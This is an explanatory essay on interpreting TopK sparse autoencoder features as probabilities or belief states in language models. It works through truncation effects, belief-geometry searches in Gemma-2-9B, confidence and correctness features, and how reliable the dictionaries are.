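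A TopK sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a k-winners-take-all code, which the interpreter imposes on a mostly dense vector. The residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers, nearly all of them nonzero at every token. One published dictionary for it has 16,384 features, about 68 of which are active at a time, though it gives each feature its own threshold instead of fixing *k*. A TopK SAE returns at most *k* features for any vector, so a sparse result isn't evidence that the model itself uses a sparse code.

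Some parts of large models keep only *k* winners. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several alternative subnetworks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and the layer runs only the highest-scoring few, such as two out of eight in Mixtral. Some models also apply a top-k rule, or a threshold that approximates one, to the units inside a block. In these cases the winners determine what the network computes. But a router ranks experts by how useful they are for the current token, which need not match any ranking of hypotheses about the world. The experts' output also goes back into a dense residual stream.

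### Features are not stored items

A TopK dictionary and one of Sparsey's coding fields both select a few units by competition, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Sparsey's coding field | TopK dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Active units | Binary, one per module | Graded, up to *k* from the whole dictionary |
| How the weights arise | Each stored input sets some weights to 1 in a single presentation | Gradient descent adjusts all directions over many millions of vectors |
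| Meaning of one unit | None alone, since it belongs to the codes of many items | Ideally, one feature of the input |
| Hypotheses | Stored items, each with its own code | No explicit list |

The last difference matters most for likelihood rankings, because a dictionary has no stored items to compare the active features with. The reader would have to supply them, for instance by recording which features each text in a set activates. Search systems can work this way. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) matches items by their sparse codes and gives rare features more weight. The resulting ranking measures similarity, so treating it as a likelihood ranking requires the same assumptions as treating Rinkus's overlaps as likelihoods.

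### What a feature's size means

Suppose a dictionary has a feature for foxes, and the feature's activation at some token is 0.3. The text might be only slightly about foxes, the model might assign a fox a probability of 0.3, or other active directions might point partly the same way as the fox feature.

Researchers usually have the first meaning in mind. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs for discovery, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to whether a single concept is present. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) notes that the size of a feature's value is thought to reflect intensity but is not well understood, and its default method ignores size.

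The training objective also favours reading a feature's size as intensity. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) treats an SAE as a fast approximation to finding the most probable explanation of a vector. On this view, each feature's size is a best estimate without an error bar, as in the sparse coding of images. The objective also assumes that features are independent, which competing hypotheses are not, because if only one animal is in the garden, evidence for a cat is evidence against a fox.

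A size could still be a probability if the layer holds a belief state in linear form, as the small transformers do. Suppose each hypothesis contributes its own direction multiplied by its probability, the directions are at right angles and have length one, and the dictionary has learned exactly these directions. The standard objective is then lowest when each size is the probability minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ at 0.2, the hen-keeper's posterior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 becomes 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the hare is no longer represented and the cat looks 2.5 times as probable as the fox instead of twice. If the layer holds log probabilities instead, adding a fixed amount to a size multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so the reader also has to know which format the layer uses.

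Interference is unavoidable because a dictionary has more directions than the vector has dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. The dot product of two random directions in 3,584 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.017. If 68 other features are each active with a size of 1, their combined effect on the fox's dot product has a standard deviation of about 0.14, which is larger than the hare's probability. Learned directions are not random, and the encoder can cancel some of the interference, but this is the same kind of problem as the chance overlaps between Sparsey's codes.

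### Two features out of eight

Even if the dictionary were perfect and each feature's activation were exactly a probability, the top-k rule would distort the distribution. Suppose eight features stand for hypotheses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.08, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. An interpreter keeps the largest few and rescales them to sum to one.

| Features kept | Probability discarded | Apparent probability of the best hypothesis | Entropy (bits) |
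|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.17 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

Keeping only the top two features preserves the best guess and the order of the top two, but makes the model look far more certain than it is. If the third, fourth and fifth hypotheses are a fox, a badger and a stoat, all of which kill hens, the chance of a predator is 23%. Shutting the hen-house is worth the trouble at 20%, but in the truncated distribution that chance is zero.

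Some of the damage comes from rescaling. Before rescaling, the two kept sizes, 0.5 and 0.2, add up to 0.7, so a reader who knows the total should be one can tell that 30% is missing, though not which hypotheses it belongs to. This check doesn't work with real features, because nobody knows what their total should be.

Training does little to prevent hypotheses from being discarded, because it penalises squared error. The six discarded hypotheses have 30% of the probability but only 7% of the vector's squared length, so a dictionary could still reconstruct the vector well without them. Real dictionaries usually keep dozens of features instead of two, but these also have to cover topic, grammar and formatting, so an unlikely hypothesis has to outscore features of all these kinds to be kept.

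### Looking for belief states in Gemma-2-9B

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in Gemma-2-9B. The model learned from ordinary text, so nobody knows what the hidden states behind that text would be.

Levinson searched for groups of features whose joint contribution to the residual stream fills a triangle, as beliefs about three states do, or the equivalent shape with more corners. Each corner would represent certainty about one state. A clustering algorithm first grouped features whose directions lie near a common low-dimensional subspace. A small network then fitted corners to each group's contribution and described each token's position as a weighted average of the corners. Like probabilities, these weights are never negative and add up to one. Levinson selected 13 groups of 4 to 26 features, 11 with three corners and two with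 four. Three of the groups formed at random for comparison passed the same geometric screening.

A triangle alone is weak evidence, because separate features might each cover one region of it without representing a mixture. In that case, the best single feature should predict the model's output as well as the position in the triangle does. Levinson tested this on the 50 tokens in each group whose probabilities varied most, fitting one linear model to predict each token's log probability from the corner weights and others to predict it from each feature alone. The win columns give the share of these tokens for which the corner weights did better than the best feature.

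| Group | Proposed meaning of the corners | Wins near the corners | Wins in the interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 (26 features) | Syntactic role | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| 512_229 (22) | Syntactic complexity | 100% | 58% | Not tested |
| 512_504 (22) | Syntactic role | 0% | 100% | Not tested |
| 512_471 (10) | Grammatical person and complexity | 0% | 84% | Not tested |
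| 768_596 (6) | Grammatical person | 98% | 16% | 0.42 |
| The other eight | Various | 0–20% | 0–16% | 0.12–0.36 (seven groups) |
| Three random groups | None | 0–22% | 0% | 0.15–0.36 |

Five of the 13 groups passed at least one of the two tests, and two passed both. According to the paper's text, no random group passed either test. According to the table's caption, one did pass in the interior, but the rows show no wins there for any random group, so the caption is probably wrong.

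The contrast with the random groups is encouraging, but the comparison with the best single feature gives the corner weights an advantage. Because the three weights add up to one, they contain two independent numbers, while a single feature contains only one. A stricter test would compare them with the best pair of features. The very small p-values (below 10⁻¹⁵ for some groups) are also weak evidence of a large effect. In the group 512_181, which won for every token, the corner weights explained 61% of the variance near the corners and the best feature explained 54%.

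Levinson then pushed the residual stream towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. The steering score is the judge's average rate of agreement under the best combination of steering method and strength. Only eight of the groups had corners that the judge could recognise well enough for this test. All eight had positive scores, but so did the random groups, and the ranges of their scores overlap almost completely.

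The exception is 768_596, the only group that passed a prediction test and had a higher steering score than every random group. Its corners seem to represent the third, first and second person. Steering worked between the third-person and first-person corners, but the judge recognised the second-person corner in only 7% of unsteered examples, and 78% of the examples near any corner were near that one. The best single feature did better than the corner weights in the interior, where a belief would be mixed. A mixture of first and third person may not represent uncertainty, since a passage can contain both. The group with the strongest predictions, 512_181, has no clear interpretation. Levinson presents the results as preliminary and does not claim that the groups represent probabilities over hidden states.

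The same procedure did find belief states in a small transformer where they were known. Levinson trained the network on five hidden processes that jointly determined each token, and the procedure found a separate group of features for each process. Linear fits from these groups explained 31% to 89% of the variance in the true beliefs. The main axes of variation in the residual stream often reflected two or three processes at once, so a feature that seems to track one process may also respond to another.

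### Confidence and correctness

Other studies have looked for features that track whether the model is unsure or wrong. Such features represent a confidence value rather than a full posterior, so a single feature might be enough.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, each paired with a right or a wrong answer. Linear probes distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.97 (the probability that the probe scores a random right answer above a random wrong one). In GPT-2, the probes explained over 35% of the variance in correctness, while none of the 24,576 features in a sparse dictionary explained as much as 6%.

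Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over many features. Seven uncorrelated features that explained 5% each would match the probe, however, so the number may not be very large. The dictionary also came from layer 6, whereas probes of GPT-2 worked best at layer 11, so some of the gap may be due to the difference in layers. Training a probe on all the layer 6 features would show whether the dictionary had lost the signal or only divided it among them.

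They use "confidence" to mean an internal signal of whether an answer is correct. This differs from an absence of doubt, because a model can assert a misconception without any doubt. The entropy of several sampled answers, grouped by meaning, reached an AUC of only 0.58 on the same questions.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used multiple-choice questions to separate uncertainty from correctness. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's probabilities for the four options and compared the most and least certain quarters of the questions. They compared confident right answers with unsure right answers, which held correctness fixed, and with confident wrong answers, which held confidence fixed. They then suppressed features they had found in Llama-3.1-8B.

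| Features more active when the model is | Number found | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, but not when it is confidently wrong | 700 | One feature alone cost 10 percentage points of accuracy |
| Confidently wrong, but not when it is unsure | 255 | Almost none on average |
| Either unsure or confidently wrong | 102 | Removing 55 raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut entropy by 75% |

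The pattern was similar in Gemma-2-9B, though accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the models. The evidence is strongest for the uncertainty features, since removing them clearly damages the answers. The inert features are harder to interpret. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, and if a feature correlated with errors only by chance, removing it would also have no effect. Only 7.5% of these features stayed in the same category in Llama when they split the questions at the median entropy instead.

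They describe the features in the last row as harmful to the output, but removing them mostly hides uncertainty. An average entropy of 0.205 nats corresponds to giving one option a probability of about 96% and dividing the rest equally, which is too confident for a model that is right 63% of the time.

Just three of the mixed features, from layer 18, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.79. When the model answered only the 53% of questions that a classifier using these features rated most likely to be answered correctly, its accuracy rose to 81%. But output entropy alone had an AUC of 0.81, so the features predicted correctness no better than the probabilities the model already outputs.

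Features can also track the format of multiple-choice questions. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt and the order of the options for two Gemma 3 models on eight datasets. They removed features that depended strongly on the option letter, prompt template, option order or topic. When they adapted an earlier hallucination detection method for comparison, 95.5% of the features it used failed this screening.

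The remaining features still predicted errors. Changing them one at a time shifted the model's preference between the right answer and its strongest rival more than changing a random feature did. But it rarely changed the answer, and the same change could help under one prompt and hurt under another. A feature can therefore help predict errors without causing them.

### Reading features in groups

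The gap between single features and probes suggests that a belief may be spread over several features, as do Levinson's five groups. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) explain how this could happen. Many concepts, such as temperature, age and the day of the week, vary along curves or surfaces in a model's activations instead of along a single direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving the activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday smoothly changed the model's predictions.

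A dictionary can represent such a curve with a few features that are active along its whole length and whose activation levels give the position, or with many features that each respond to one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues compare the responses of these local features to the tuning curves of neurons. They find that real dictionaries mix the two solutions, splitting some stretches more finely than necessary and covering others with several redundant features.

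This would explain why changing one feature often has erratic effects, since the change pushes the activation off the curve. It would also explain why dictionaries trained from different starting points contain different features, since the same curve can be divided in many ways. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for groups by analysing which features are often active together and which exclude each other. Comparing only the features' directions can miss a group, because features for opposite ends of a curve may point in very different directions.

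If a group of features covers a variable as a population of neurons does, a reader could in principle recover a distribution over that variable from the sizes of all the group's activations. But when the features for 10 °C and 20 °C are both half active, they may represent either uncertainty between the two temperatures or confidence that the temperature is 15 °C. Studying the group's responses to many known temperatures could help separate these cases, which can't be distinguished from either feature alone.

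However, grouping features does not guarantee stable effects. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the output scores changed. The changes rarely lay along a single direction. Features for stored facts, such as the country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions. Features for operations on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word, mostly had scattered effects because the word to copy was different each time. If a feature helps update a belief, its effect on the output should likewise depend on which hypotheses are under consideration, so researchers would need to predict that effect separately for each context.

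### How reliable is the dictionary?

Reading features in groups does not help if the dictionary contains the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find the right ones, using artificial vectors built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some were much rarer than others, as in real data, it recovered 43%, and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%. All four designs still explained about 71% of the variance, because they found the most common features.

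They then trained dictionaries on real activations from Gemma-2-2B while keeping one part random. In some, the encoder or decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and in others the directions could move only a limited distance from them. The partly random dictionaries scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting known concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores on these tests therefore don't establish that a dictionary has found the features the model uses.

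The unfrozen parts of these dictionaries still learned from the data, so the result does not show that trained and random dictionaries are interchangeable. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* replaced the whole encoder with a random one of the same width and similar sparsity. The trained dictionary was significantly better in 16 of 17 comparisons and tied in the other. On formal mathematics, its lead was 0.10 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training adds information about which items are similar, but this test does not show whether individual features match those of the model.

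Huang and colleagues found a weakness specific to the top-k rule. They paraphrased texts and measured how often a feature that was active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. In GPT-2, features active on more than half of the inputs almost always stayed active. Features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs stayed active much less often, and raising *k* made them less stable.

| Features kept (*k*) | Rare features that stay active | Inputs with nearly tied scores at the cutoff |
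|---|---|---|
| 32 | 65% | 10% |
| 64 | 59% | 27% |
| 128 | 50% | 54% |

Most of the losses occurred near the cutoff, where a small change in wording can reorder the scores. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94% dropped out, compared with less than 1% of those farthest above it. Some rare features may respond to particular words and so ought to drop out when those words change. Reconstruction, the usual measure of quality, improved as *k* rose, so it would not reveal the problem. Adding a training objective that penalised reordering at the cutoff when a text was paraphrased raised the stability of rare features by about 9 percentage points.

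When the activations encode a posterior, a small *k* discards unlikely hypotheses, as in the example with eight features, while a large *k* keeps more of them but may make the appearance of any particular one depend on the phrasing. Dictionaries also tend to miss features that are rare in the training data. All three problems affect the tail of the distribution, so an inactive feature is only weak evidence that the model has ruled out the corresponding hypothesis.

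A more direct check is to replace a model's activations with their reconstructions and run the rest of the model on them. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) uses this method to derive an upper bound on the original model's average prediction loss. The bound adds the loss of the model that runs on reconstructions to the change that reconstruction causes, with allowances for missing features and limited data. For GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the bound was lower than the loss from giving every token the same probability.

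That standard is easy to meet, and an average over next tokens could hide large errors about unlikely hypotheses. A stricter test would use a network with a known posterior, such as the transformer that Jerpelea trained on text with a planted variable. Researchers could fit one probe to its original vectors and another to the reconstructions, then compare how well each recovers the probabilities of the seven less likely states.
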